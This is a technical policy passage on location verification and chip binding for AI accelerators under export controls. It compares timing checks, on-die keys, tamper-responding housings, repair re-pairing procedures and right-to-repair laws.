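The BMC on an accelerator board poses a similar problem to the dishonest reader, because the owner may be able to change its firmware. The key holder is a better choice, but it needs a clock that the owner cannot control. Chakraborty and colleagues' SIM card gets its clock signal from the phone, and they warn that pausing the signal could distort the card's measurement of time. If an accelerator's key holder used a clock signal from the board, the owner could slow the signal during each wait and make a late reply appear to be on time. An oscillator inside the key holder would make this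 much harder.

In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of Rambus explains that when a chip tries to work out its own location by timing well-known servers, the operator of a private data centre can impersonate those servers and make them seem close. His remedy is to authenticate the network traffic. If the verifier's own server measures the time, the owner cannot make an authenticated reply arrive before the die has sent it, so interference can only make the die look farther away.

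### Three options for an accelerator board

The cheapest option is a deadline on the existing link. The key holder already requests a tag from the die, so it could refuse to sign if the tag starts to arrive too late. Assuming the die normally responds within 100 microseconds, a deadline of that length would keep it within 15 km of the key holder. Timing ordinary acknowledgement signals on the wires would not work, because the adapter can generate them without the secret. An SPDM session would work if the chips finished its public-key calculations before the timer started.

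The die would have to respond promptly while running a customer's program. In Puddu's tests, a fully loaded processor took up to 20 microseconds to compute its answer, compared with 6 to 10 normally, which suggests this is achievable. The key holder would need firmware that can enforce the deadline, which many existing chips may not support.

A bit-by-bit exchange such as Hancke and Kuhn's could be far more precise. A tolerance of 20 nanoseconds would limit the distance to 3 metres. The circuits would be small, but both chips would need new silicon and a direct connection. That precision could matter to a cloud customer who wants to know which server is in use, but an export authority has little need for it.

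The verifier could also time the die's replies directly from a trusted server near the site. The die would return a quick authenticated reply and sign a record of the exchange afterwards, so that signing does not affect the timing. The fingerprinting test from Tee and Happel is much too slow for this purpose. Network congestion might make a nearby die seem too distant, but the verifier can repeat the test and use the fastest reply. If 200 rented servers cost $2,000 each per year, timing 100,000 accelerators would cost $4 per accelerator per year.

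| Option | Who measures the time | How the owner might cheat | Greatest possible distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline of 100 microseconds on the link | The key holder | Slow the key holder's clock | 15 km from the key holder |
| Bit-by-bit exchange with a tolerance of 20 nanoseconds | The key holder | Slow the clock, or extract the answers from the die in advance | 3 metres from the key holder |
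| Direct reply within 1 millisecond | The verifier's server | Compromise or move the server | 150 km from the server |

For the options that rely on the key holder, the verifier still has to locate the key holder separately. All three options fail if a decoy has a copy of the die's secret.

Neighbouring accelerators could provide an additional check. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida describes a system in which machines regularly contact their neighbours, so an owner who wants to move one unnoticed has to move them all. The replies would need a strict time limit, because otherwise a machine that had been moved could reply over a network connection and still seem present.

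Direct timing makes the key holder's location irrelevant. But a die that can authenticate itself to a remote server already has its own key, so there is much less reason for a separate key holder.

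## Putting the key on the die or sealing both parts together

A compute die with its own identity key can sign its own attestations, so there is no second chip to transplant. A manufacturer that still wants two chips can seal them into a housing that destroys the keys when someone opens it. Both designs avoid having to bind two chips across a board that the owner can rewire.

### Security blocks inside the processor

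Caliptra is an open-source security block that chip designers can build into their own processors. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project, and its targets include data-centre GPUs, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a slide presentation. Revision 2.1 of the specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, gives each die an identity as follows:

1. The factory writes a random seed into the die's fuses in encrypted form.
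2. At power-on, Caliptra's hardware decrypts the seed, derives a secret from it and immediately clears the decrypted value.
3. Permanent start-up code uses the secret to produce an identity key, which the manufacturer certified in the factory. The code can use this key but cannot read it.
4. The identity key certifies a second key, which in turn certifies keys that depend on the firmware, as in other DICE designs.

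The owner can change the second key by writing new random values into spare fuses, which have room for two such values. This protects a buyer if someone copied the seed before delivery. It does not help an export authority that suspects the buyer, so the authority's register should list the first key, which the owner cannot change. The manufacturer cannot change that key either, so a laboratory that extracts the seed can impersonate the die permanently.

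Because Caliptra sits inside the processor, its main benefit is removing the wires between chips as a point of attack. CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass a separate root of trust by tampering with its connection to the flash memory, and considers a block inside the processor much harder to defeat. Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package. It includes disturbing the chip electrically and inferring keys from power use, but countermeasures are strongly recommended but not required, so two accelerators with Caliptra could differ in how well they resist an owner with laboratory equipment.

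Microsoft's Pluton applies the same idea to PCs. Microsoft (2020) said that attackers had begun to target the connection between a PC's processor and its TPM, and that Pluton removes this target by moving the security functions into the processor. Microsoft had already used the design in its Xbox consoles, a useful precedent because a console's owner may be the attacker. Microsoft's David Weston, quoted in Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Pluton Processors* (2020), said that the Xbox trusts no data or connections from outside its main chip. One of the first PCs with Pluton, a Lenovo model with an AMD processor, followed in January 2022, according to Microsoft's *CES 2022 chip to cloud security* (2022). Pluton in a server's main processor would not identify the accelerator, which needs its own security block.

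Arm's Runtime Security Engine (RSE) is a separate core on the same die as the main processor cores. According to Trusted Firmware-A's *Runtime Security Engine (RSE)*, it starts first, from its own permanent code, then checks and loads the first firmware for the other cores. Those cores send it later measurements through a mailbox on the die. An attacker with access to the board can redirect measurements meant for a TPM to another chip, but measurements sent to the RSE don't travel over the board's wires. The RSE can also derive a signing key and give it to the software that manages protected virtual machines. A bug in that software could leak the key, whereas Caliptra can keep its keys and sign on other software's behalf.

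### Several dies in one package

Putting the key on the die solves the binding problem only if the accelerator has one die. NVIDIA's B200 already has two compute dies, and accelerators also have stacks of memory in the same package. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out risks at the connections between these parts and the interposer, the layer inside the package that joins them (not the attacker's device of the same name). If only one die has the key, its signature provides no evidence about the others.

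An attacker would have to remove working dies from the package and mount them in a new one, which is much harder than desoldering a secure element. The manufacturer can make this harder still by pairing the dies with a shared secret when it assembles the package. Pairing is easier in a package than on a board because one company usually controls the whole assembly and repair shops do not replace individual dies. Alternatively, each compute die can have its own key and sign composite evidence with the others.

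### Why manufacturers keep separate chips

A TPM maker can have one chip certified and sell it for many different computers. But a security block inside an accelerator changes with the rest of the chip, so a certificate for one generation may not cover the next. CHIPS Alliance leaves certification outside Caliptra's scope, so each company using the block has to arrange its own.

Purchasing rules add to the demand for TPMs. The US Department of Defense's *TPM Use Cases* cites a 2014 instruction to buy computers with TPM version 1.2 or later. That requirement alone does not determine whether the TPM must be a separate chip. But Anurag Agrawal of the research firm Techaisle, quoted on longform.social, says highly regulated customers prefer certified, separate TPMs. Such customers can have both a TPM and an on-die key, since Caliptra can also authenticate the processor to a TPM.

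A separate chip can also control the flash memory. If an update damages the processor's firmware, the chip can restore a working copy before the processor starts. In its simpler mode, Caliptra leaves updates and recovery to such a chip. CHIPS Alliance argues that this does not weaken security, because an attacker with physical access can block recovery wherever the manufacturer puts the recovery function. A manufacturer can therefore keep the external root of trust to repair the firmware and still move the identity key onto the die.

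An on-die key is harder to make independent of the chip maker. A government that distrusts an American accelerator may also distrust a key that its maker designed into it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes FlexHEG, a system that adds a "guarantee processor" to each accelerator. This processor could sign claims about the accelerator's location or use, or enforce rules on it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a small, separate processor can have a public design, which outsiders could compare with scans of randomly chosen chips. An accelerator could also contain three such processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority's answer.

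Nobody can add a security block to a die after it has been made. *Technical Options* considers two retrofits. The first is new firmware for small processors already on the die, of which NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly have between 10 and 40. This keeps the key on the die but needs the manufacturer's help. The second is a plug-in card or a new version of the server's removable management module. Such modules are easy for both installers and smugglers to replace, and an attacker can more easily feed them false readings because they are not on the accelerator's main data path.

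### Housings that erase their keys

Hardware security modules have used protective housings for decades. In a typical design, the walls contain a mesh of fine conductors, and a battery-powered circuit monitors the mesh even when the module is off. Cutting or drilling through the wall changes the mesh's electrical properties, so the circuit erases the keys.

The US government's FIPS 140 standard grades such protection, and level 4 is the highest grade. *Technical Options* counted four devices with that rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Their makers publish little about the defences, so outsiders cannot easily judge how long one would withstand an attack by a government laboratory.

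A housing can also work without a battery, by acting as a PUF. The electrical properties of its mesh produce a key *k_E*, and the chip stores its signing key *sk* only in encrypted form:

k_E = PUF(mesh)

stored value = Enc(k_E, sk)

At start-up, the circuit measures the mesh, derives *k_E* and decrypts *sk*. It then monitors the mesh and deletes both keys if it detects tampering. If someone opens the housing while the power is off, the damaged mesh no longer produces *k_E*, so the circuit cannot decrypt *sk*. Measuring the mesh to derive a key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop an attack on a running chip. *Technical Options* therefore suggests adding sensors that respond within milliseconds.

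The factory records which die and key holder it sealed together in the housing, and a later signature shows the verifier that the housing has not detected anyone separating them. The die may contribute nothing to that signature, so the design does not meet the strict definition of binding. It still stops a plain transplant and keeps the two parts close together without a timing check, but the owner can move the whole housing.

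FlexHEG would put the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor in one housing. If someone tampered with it, the housing would wipe the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs verifiable claims. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The housing could optionally also blow many tiny fuses on the accelerator to disable it permanently.

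Erasing the key alerts the verifier, because the accelerator stops attesting, but the accelerator still works. Disabling the chip removes its resale value but makes false alarms expensive. If 0.1% of housings triggered by mistake, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each would lose $3 million of hardware each year.

A PUF housing could disable the accelerator less drastically by encrypting something the accelerator needs to run, such as its firmware. But many accelerators use the same firmware, so one leaked copy could defeat the protection on all of them. Encrypting values measured separately for each die would be better, if an attacker could not measure them again.

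A cheaper kind of housing only shows whether someone has opened it. Seals and cameras, like those inspectors use for nuclear material, need no battery or erasing circuit. Some older seals can be defeated, but an owner would have to defeat them on many accelerators. If an owner opened 10% of a large fleet and left visible signs each time, an inspector checking 30 random units would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. This works only where inspectors can enter, and the verifier learns nothing between visits.

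### Altering a die or opening a housing

Some supporters of the on-die design consider it more promising than a separate verification chip held in place by tamper protection. A protective housing gives an attacker many possible ways in, whereas changing the logic of a finished die requires editing microscopic structures beneath or between more than a dozen layers of metal. Designers could also scatter many copies of a checking circuit among the more than 80 billion transistors of a modern accelerator. To train a leading AI model, an attacker would need thousands of altered dies that work reliably for weeks.

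Critics reply that laboratories already edit finished chips commercially. University machines cost roughly $100 to $350 an hour, and by one estimate a single modification costs less than $1,000 and takes about a day of preparation. Altering 10,000 accelerators at $1,000 each would cost $10 million, compared with $300 million to buy them at $30,000 each. At a day per accelerator, the work would occupy 40 people for a year. Those figures would not deter a determined government, but they are based partly on work with a cheap microcontroller whose structures are much larger than an accelerator's. Finer tools exist at several times the price, and it is uncertain how many accelerators would survive the work.

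The argument about altering logic matters more for rules that a die enforces, such as a licence requirement, than for the die's identity. To fool a location check, a smuggler only has to copy the die's key into a decoy, and extra copies of a checking circuit do not make that key harder to read. An on-die key still seems the better basis for export checks, because the alternative gives the owner both a housing and a separate chip to attack. Putting a housing around an accelerator with an on-die key would add a second obstacle.

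The weakest tamper detectors give little protection. HP sold laptops that could wipe themselves when someone removed the cover. In ITPro's *HP to make fix for TPM vulnerability an industry standard*, HP's Ian Pratt recalls a training session at a security conference that taught people how to disable the switch that detects removal. A mesh leaves an attacker fewer gaps than a single switch because it covers the whole wall.

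### HP's TPM Guard

HP has since adopted a compromise that keeps the TPM separate but protects its connection to the processor. HP (2026) announced TPM Guard for business PCs on 24 March. It encrypts all traffic between the two chips, using new firmware in both. Without this encryption, attackers with about $20 of equipment could intercept the traffic in under a minute and obtain the key to an encrypted disk.

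HP says in SecurityWeek's *Dell and HP Roll Out Quantum-Resistant Device Security* that it establishes a shared hardware key during manufacturing to tie the TPM to one particular processor. A TPM moved to another computer will not release its secrets, even if someone replays the measurements it expects. The operating system and applications need no changes.

HP's design uses a shared secret and has the TPM check the device it is connected to, which is the direction this binding needs. HP describes the TPM as inoperable once removed, so it should refuse to sign for a decoy as well as refuse to release stored data. The Trusted Computing Group's 2023 guidance protected only the stored data.

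However, HP designed it for a stolen laptop, and its public explanation doesn't cover how the processor protects the shared key from altered firmware. Exposure to altered firmware is the weakness that led the Trusted Computing Group to move away from a fixed secret in its 2026 draft. HP also mentions no time limit on the encrypted connection, so someone might relay it to a processor elsewhere.

HP planned to release TPM Guard in July 2026 as a free firmware update for selected PCs, and to build it into later models. The shared key dates from manufacturing, so the selected PCs presumably left the factory ready for the update. HP worked with AMD and Intel on the design and has proposed it to the Trusted Computing Group as a standard. Pratt expects the resulting TPM standard to take a couple of years to roll out.

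An accelerator version would need similar cooperation from the GPU maker, because the compute die has to hold the shared key. Agrawal calls HP's approach "a brilliant maneuver" against Pluton because regulated customers can keep their certified TPMs. The choice is less clear for accelerators, since a GPU maker that has to change the die anyway could put the signing key on it.

### Cooling, price and repair

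Heat is the main obstacle to copying an existing security module's housing. A current data-centre GPU can produce 1,000 watts. If a plastic mesh layer 0.1 millimetres thick covered 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, and conducted heat at 0.3 watts per metre per degree, the temperature difference across it would be:

ΔT = 1,000 × 0.0001 / (0.3 × 0.0016) ≈ 208 °C

No accelerator could run like that. The designer would have to put the metal cooling plate inside the mesh and run coolant pipes, power cables and data cables through the wall. Each opening would need its own protection against probing.

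The table compares costs under rough assumptions. The on-die figure spreads the earlier estimate of $20 million in development over two million accelerators. The housing figure includes $150 for the mesh, sensors and assembly, $200 for altered cooling, and $30 million in development spread over one million accelerators.

| Design | Extra cost per accelerator | When it could arrive | Effect on repair |
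|---|---|---|---|
| Key on the die | About $10 | Next chip generation, or a firmware update if the die already has a suitable key | None beyond replacing the die |
| Tamper-responding housing | About $380 | After a redesign of the board and cooling | Parts inside become hard to reach |
| Protected link to a separate chip | A few dollars | Firmware update if both chips have suitable storage, otherwise next generation | Both chips need a new pairing if one fails |

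The on-die estimate is for adding a key to a chip that the manufacturer is designing anyway. Redesigning an existing chip solely to add a key might cost $500 million, or $250 per accelerator over two million units, and would take years.

Making accelerators harder to repair could cost more than the housing itself. Suppose 1% of accelerators a year develop a fault that a workshop could repair for $2,000, but a sealed unit needs a $30,000 replacement. The extra cost is $280 per accelerator per year, or $1,400 over five years, unless an authorised workshop can open and reseal the housing. Enclosing a whole tray or rack would reduce the number of housings, but replacing one failed part could then require opening the protection around every accelerator inside.

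## Repair, returns and re-pairing

A pairing that nobody can change is the hardest to abuse, but when one chip fails, the owner has to scrap the other as well. If someone can pair the working chip with a replacement, it stays in use, but that person can also pair the key holder with a decoy chip and record the change as routine maintenance.

The cost of a permanent pairing depends on which chip fails. If the key holder is a $2 secure element on the same module as a $30,000 accelerator, the owner loses a working accelerator when the secure element fails, but only a working $2 chip when the accelerator die fails. At an assumed failure rate of 0.1% a year for secure elements, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would lose 100 working accelerators annually, worth $3 million.

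The manufacturer could avoid most of this loss by putting two secure elements on each module, pairing both with the die and keeping one in reserve. Each has a 0.5% chance of failing over five years. If the failures are independent, both fail on about 3 modules in 100,000, compared with 500 if each module had only one. The spare does not help a smuggler, because it also will not sign without its die.

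If the key holder is a TPM or BMC on the server's main board, the pairing needs to be renewable. One such key holder may serve eight accelerators, so if the pairing were permanent, a single main board failure would make $240,000 worth of working hardware unusable. Technicians also move accelerators between servers.

### How often accelerators fail

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 language models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. If each of the 148 was a different GPU, the annual rate was:

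148 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 6.1%

For 100,000 GPUs, that would be 6,100 a year, or 17 a day. Another 72 interruptions came from the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the compute die. Data centre technicians cannot replace this memory separately, so a permanent memory fault can put a working die out of service.

More recent figures from Meta are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Faulty GPU computation caused 50 of the 678 interruptions, and HBM caused 155. The table converts both sets of figures to annual rates, assuming eight GPUs per server for the newer job.

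| Source | Faults included | Annual rate per GPU | Faults a year among 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Faulty GPUs | 6.1% | 6,100 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Faulty GPUs and HBM | 9.1% | 9,100 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Faulty GPU computation | 0.8% | 770 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Faulty GPU computation and HBM | 3.2% | 3,200 |

The newer rates may be too low for larger clusters. At those rates, 100,000 GPUs would have 29 interruptions of all kinds per day, but Salpekar and colleagues estimate one every 18 minutes at that scale, or 80 a day.

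Many faults, however, do not require a replacement. *Leto* (2026) cites data from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs, where restarting resolved 73%. If those shares applied to the 6,100 GPU faults, between 1,600 and 4,700 would remain after a restart. This range is rough because the percentages include software failures. One bad machine can also cause several interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 numerical errors to seven servers.

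*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. These rates presumably cover all the hardware in a server, not only the GPUs.

A reasonable planning figure for 100,000 accelerators is 3,000 replacements a year, or about eight a day, though the true number could be several times higher or lower. At eight a day, re-pairing is too frequent to handle each case as an exception.

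### A failed key holder or BMC

In an ordinary return, the operator diagnoses the fault, obtains a return merchandise authorisation (RMA) from the manufacturer, installs a spare and sends the faulty part to a workshop. With a binding, someone also has to pair the new combination of chips, update the register and revoke the removed part's identity.

Replacing a failed key holder is the safest re-pairing to allow, because the die is still there and can prove its identity. If the pairing relies on a shared secret, a die with fused secrets must use up one of its spare sets of fuses. A die that derives the secret from the key holder's serial number can produce a new one at any time, but it should require the manufacturer's permission and encrypt the secret so that only the new key holder can read it. Otherwise, an owner could obtain the secret already in use by giving the old key holder's serial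 number, and copy that secret into a decoy.

The other designs need less work. A fingerprint belongs to the die, so the verifier keeps the existing references and links them to the new key holder's public key. For an assembly record, the manufacturer enters the new public key and signs the record again. For composite attestation, the die and the new key holder authenticate each other before the manufacturer registers them as a pair.

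The manufacturer has to revoke the old key holder's public key in every case, even if the chip appears to be dead, because a chip with a broken connection may work again on another board.

A BMC that only forwards signed reports has no pairing to renew, so a technician can replace it like any other part. But if the BMC countersigns reports or holds the accelerators' identity keys, replacing it changes the records of every accelerator in the server.

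### A failed compute die

Replacing the die is the riskiest repair because it changes the component whose presence the verifier wants to establish. If the pairing uses a shared secret, the old key holder has to accept a secret from a different die, and a smuggler would want it to accept one from a decoy.

If the key holder and the compute die are on one module, the operator can avoid re-pairing them on site by returning the whole module and installing another that the factory has already paired. Nobody in the data centre needs to be able to pair chips, and the register only has to record that one module has left the site and another has arrived. Discarding the old key holder costs a few dollars.

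If the key holder is on the server's main board, replacing the die requires a new pairing. The new die needs its own secret, registered fingerprints or certificate before anyone installs it. For weekly fingerprint checks, registering the 3,000 replacements would take about 5,100 GPU hours a year, or about $15,000 at $3 an hour. With composite attestation, the TPM also has to create a new signing key, as it does after a firmware update.

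The manufacturer must revoke the old die, which could otherwise serve as a decoy if its security block still works. It should keep the die's fingerprint references, because a test with an unused seed might identify the accelerator if it is repaired and turns up elsewhere.

### A replaced board

If a power regulator or connector fails but both chips survive, a workshop can move the chips to a new board together, and they can keep their shared secret. The workshop also has to move any flash memory that holds the encrypted secret, or copy its contents. The manufacturer then issues a record with the new board's serial number and withdraws the old record, so that nobody can use the discarded board's label on a replica.

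The new board may supply power slightly differently, so the verifier should check that the fingerprint still matches before accepting the repair. Under composite attestation, the chips can keep their identities but should authenticate each other again over the new connections.

Replacing a server's main board is more disruptive if the board carries the TPM. Every accelerator in the server then needs a new pairing, and the server needs a new platform certificate, not just a delta certificate.

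| Design | Key holder fails | Compute die fails | Board fails, both chips survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared secret | Old die and new key holder need a new secret | New die and old key holder need a new secret | Chips keep the secret |
| Fingerprint | Link the old references to the new public key | Register the new die | Check that the fingerprint still matches |
| Assembly record | Replace the public key | Replace the die identity | Replace the board serial number |
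| Composite attestation | Die authenticates the new key holder | Key holder authenticates the new die and creates a new signing key | Chips authenticate each other again |

### False failure reports and parts that survive

Suppose an owner reports that a working accelerator has failed, receives a replacement, pairs it with the old key holder and ships the original abroad. The register's only error is that it lists the original as scrap. None of the binding designs can detect this, because the replacement is genuine and at the site, so every later check passes.

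A false report can also let one die answer for two accelerators. Suppose the owner claims that die B has failed and asks to pair its key holder with die A, which the owner says is a spare. If die A still has a valid record with its own key holder, it can then answer for both accelerators while the owner sends die B abroad. A register can prevent this by refusing to pair the same die twice. It should also revoke a key holder's old record before activating the new one, so that both are never valid at once.

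A similar trick starts with a false report about the key holder. If the manufacturer then pairs the die with a new key holder but leaves the old record valid, the same die can support two sets of signatures, and a verifier that counts key holders would count one accelerator as two.

The manufacturer can defeat most false reports of die failure by requiring the return of the old accelerator. If it still works, the owner has gained only a newer unit. The manufacturer should identify the returned die by making it sign a nonce. A completely dead die cannot sign, so someone has to examine it physically. That examination matters because the alleged smugglers of Super Micro's servers had thousands of non-working replicas.

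Returned accelerators can still go missing at the workshop or recycler. Revoking their identities stops them from acting as decoys but not from computing. A die that failed because of one bad memory stack may still be valuable to a buyer who can repair the package or tolerate reduced memory. If 2% of 3,000 accelerators returned each year escaped destruction, 60 a year would go missing. The manufacturer could blow fuses to disable each returned die that still works well enough for this, and have two people witness the crushing of the rest.

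### Apple's parts pairing

Apple has faced the repair side of the dilemma on a much larger scale. After someone replaces an iPhone's main circuit board or its fingerprint or face sensor, Apple's software has to link the sensor to the Secure Enclave, the phone's isolated security processor, according to Apple's *iPhone Introduction*. Face ID or Touch ID won't work until then, according to Apple's *Use Repair Assistant to finish an iPhone or iPad repair*. On the iPhone 18 Pro, the owner cannot use the camera if the repair is unfinished.

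Apple (2024) defended pairing as critical to the phone's privacy, security and safety, but announced that it would make repairs with used parts easier. The phone would calibrate genuine parts, new or used, after installation, and future phones would accept used biometric sensors.

Allowing repairs with used parts could have made stolen phones more valuable as a source of parts, so Apple checks where a part came from. If it came from a phone that its owner has locked or reported lost, the repaired phone restricts the part's calibration (MacRumors, *Apple to Allow Used Parts for Repairs, Starting With iPhone 15 Lineup*, 2024).

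An accelerator manufacturer could use Apple's method. Any workshop could request a new pairing, but the register would reject any die listed as missing, scrapped or still in use elsewhere. This would allow independent repair without letting every repairer approve a decoy. But unlike the owner of a stolen phone, who wants the theft reported, an accelerator's owner may be the person hiding its disappearance.

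### US laws against parts pairing

By July 2026, 13 US states had some kind of repair law, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026). Oregon was the first to restrict parts pairing, in a law its governor signed in March 2024 (Reinhart's *Oregon Passes Right to Repair Law*). Colorado and Washington followed. All three states define parts pairing as using software to identify components through a unique identifier, which would cover most of the bindings considered here.

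The laws stop manufacturers from using pairing to block a working replacement part, reduce a product's performance or display misleading warnings, but they do not prohibit pairing itself. Oregon's *Senate Bill 1596* (2024) applies to household products and exempts anything never sold at retail to consumers. Washington State's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1483* (2025) has similar limits. Neither is likely to affect data-centre accelerators.

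Colorado's broader law, *House Bill 24-1121* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), covers hardware that depends on digital electronics, and servers are not among its listed exceptions. Ubergizmo (2024) describes it as covering data-centre and business equipment. The restriction on pairing applies to equipment first manufactured, and sold or used in Colorado, after 1 January 2026.

Whether a binding complies would depend on what happens after an unauthorised repair. Colorado explicitly allows pairing that records and displays a product's repair history, so a register of pairs should be acceptable. An accelerator that refused to compute with an unapproved key holder would probably break the rule. An accelerator that computes normally but cannot attest is the hard case. A manufacturer could argue that the replacement part still works. The owner could reply that attestation is one of its functions,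 especially if customers will not rent an accelerator without it.

Colorado also requires manufacturers to give owners and independent repairers the tools they provide for repairs. Tools that would override anti-theft measures are exempt, but only if the owner set those measures. An export binding protects against the owner, so the exemption does not obviously apply. Another clause denies owners permission to alter equipment in ways that violate federal law, which would help if the Chip Security Act made binding compulsory. An online service that authorises repairs for everyone on equal terms seems less likely to cause legal trouble than a tool reserved for the manufacturer's own workshops.

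Manufacturers tried to narrow the law in 2026. A bill to exempt information technology intended for critical infrastructure passed Colorado's Senate 22 to 13, with support from the Consumer Technology Association (2026), an industry group. On 27 April, a House committee voted 7 to 4 to postpone it indefinitely (Colorado General Assembly's *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair* (2026)). The first lawsuits followed that summer, when a company that connects customers with repair technicians sued the makers of payment terminals, meeting cameras and film equipment, alleging that they withheld parts and software (Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026)). These cases concern access to repair materials, so they may not settle how the law treats pairing.

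### Processors locked to one server maker

AMD's Platform Secure Boot (PSB) can permanently pair a data-centre processor with a server maker's signing key. The processor checks that its start-up firmware has the maker's signature. AMD told ServeTheHome, in a statement quoted by Planet 3DNow!, that its processors leave the factory unlocked. The first time a processor runs in a motherboard with PSB enabled, it sets fuses that record the maker's signing key. From then on, it works only in boards that use the same key.

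Locking a processor to one vendor's servers protects the server against malicious firmware. Tom's Hardware's *Lenovo Using PSB on Threadripper and EPYC Systems To Reduce CPU Tampering* adds that it makes stolen processors harder to use. But it also affects honest resale, because a processor from a Dell server won't work in a Lenovo server, even if both companies have finished with it. ServeTheHome argued that this severely shortens the useful life of systems and creates waste. Its *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs* reports that Lenovo later confirmed it was locking processors in its servers too.

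The PSB lock disrupts repairs less than a permanent pairing between two individual chips, because the processor accepts any board from the same maker. If a Dell motherboard fails, another Dell board can replace it. But this also makes PSB useless as a binding, since a smuggler could move a locked processor to any of that maker's servers. PSB also has the processor check the board's firmware without the board checking the processor, so a security chip on the board would still sign for a decoy processor.

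ServeTheHome's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen CPUs with AMD PSB the Video* suggested letting owners permanently release a processor for resale, perhaps by blowing all its remaining fuses. The processor would then work in any system with PSB disabled but could never use PSB again.

A similar release could be used for accelerators that are no longer subject to export controls. The die would work in any board, but the register would never accept it in another pair. The manufacturer would have to require the export authority's approval, because otherwise a smuggler could legally remove the binding.

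### Tachographs and dishonest workshops

The closest precedent for pairing devices under a hostile owner is the digital tachograph, which records driving time and speed in European lorries and buses. Drivers and their employers have a reason to falsify its readings, which may show that a driver has exceeded the legal hours. The recorder gets its speed data from a motion sensor on the gearbox, so the two must be securely paired to prevent someone from feeding it signals from a false sensor.

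The EU gives approved workshops the power to pair these parts. Technicians use a workshop card, one of four types of tachograph card covered by guidance from the EU's Joint Research Centre. Pairing requires both halves of a key, one stored in the recorder and the other on the card. The card also authorises calibration, which the regulation on EUR-Lex (2024) defines as updating or confirming the vehicle details in the recorder's memory.

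This arrangement lets thousands of lorries return to the road without waiting for the original manufacturer, but it has not eliminated fraud. Seals did not reliably reveal tampering with the equipment, the encryption had weaknesses, and drivers misused their cards. Some approved workshops were fraudulent or negligent. A dishonest technician with a valid card could create a pairing that the recorder accepted, without needing to break the existing one.

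As part of its response, the EU introduced a second generation of recorders in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799 Annex IC* (2016). Workshops can calibrate these recorders only with second-generation cards. The new cards also work in older recorders, so drivers can use one card in both. Accelerator manufacturers could likewise use new keys to authorise pairing for each product generation, so that keys leaked from an old workshop could not authorise pairing for new products.

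The EU regulation also distinguishes an "event", which may result from attempted fraud, from a "fault", which may result from a malfunction. Accelerator registers need the same distinction, although the evidence may look identical at first. A key holder that stops responding could be broken, or its owner could have removed the die.

Accelerators have an advantage over lorries here because they sit in data centres with network connections. A workshop can request permission for each repair, so it does not need a card that can authorise pairings on its own. The manufacturer can also see all the other requests from the same workshop.

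### Authorising each repair online

A manufacturer could authorise the replacement of a key holder as follows:

1. The workshop opens a repair case and gives the number of the existing record.
2. The manufacturer's server sends a nonce, which the die and the new key holder each sign.
3. The server checks that both chips are genuine and that neither appears in another valid record.
4. The server revokes the old record.
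5. The die draws its own nonce, *q*, and sends it to the server.
6. The server returns a signed permit for this pair.
7. The die checks the permit, completes the pairing and answers a test challenge.
8. The manufacturer signs the new record.

With *id* for the die's identity, *pk′* for the new key holder's public key and *sk_M* for the manufacturer's private key, the permit is:

π = Sign(sk_M, id ‖ pk′ ‖ q)

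The die accepts the permit only while it stores the nonce *q*, so a thief cannot save the permit and use it later. The permit also cannot be used for a different key holder. If the die has failed instead, the key holder generates *q* and checks a permit that names the new die. Staff at a data centre without an internet connection could carry the nonce and permit on a memory stick.

The extra time should matter little. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that the schedules of outside service firms were the main limit on repair time for a cluster of up to 2,144 accelerators in 2025. Large operators also keep spares. Salpekar and colleagues describe reserving a few GPUs to take over immediately from failed ones. If those spares are already paired and recorded at the site, work can resume before anyone authorises a repair.

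Online authorisation concentrates power in the manufacturer. Someone who stole *sk_M*, or bribed an employee who could use it, could approve any number of decoys. The manufacturer should keep the key in a hardware security module that limits how many permits it signs per hour. The manufacturer also needs a plan in case it goes out of business, or owners of working accelerators could lose the ability to repair them.

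### Comparing the safeguards

The table assumes 3,000 replacements a year in a fleet of 100,000 accelerators. The costs are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What an owner could still do | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online authorisation | Pairing a decoy, or one die with two key holders | Falsely report a failure and keep the old accelerator | About $200,000 beyond the cost of the register |
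| Two-person approval | Fraud by one employee | Bribe both people | $45,000, at 15 minutes per repair |
| Return of the old part | Keeping an accelerator after a false report | Return a replica, or steal the part after its return | $900,000, at $300 for shipping and inspection |
| Limit per site | Many false reports from one place | Stay below the limit | Inspections when a site exceeds it |
| Delayed activation | Disappearing with the old part before anyone notices | Wait | A period without valid attestations |
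| Audits of repair rates | Sustained fraud across many sites | Hide a few cases among real failures | $250,000 for an analyst |

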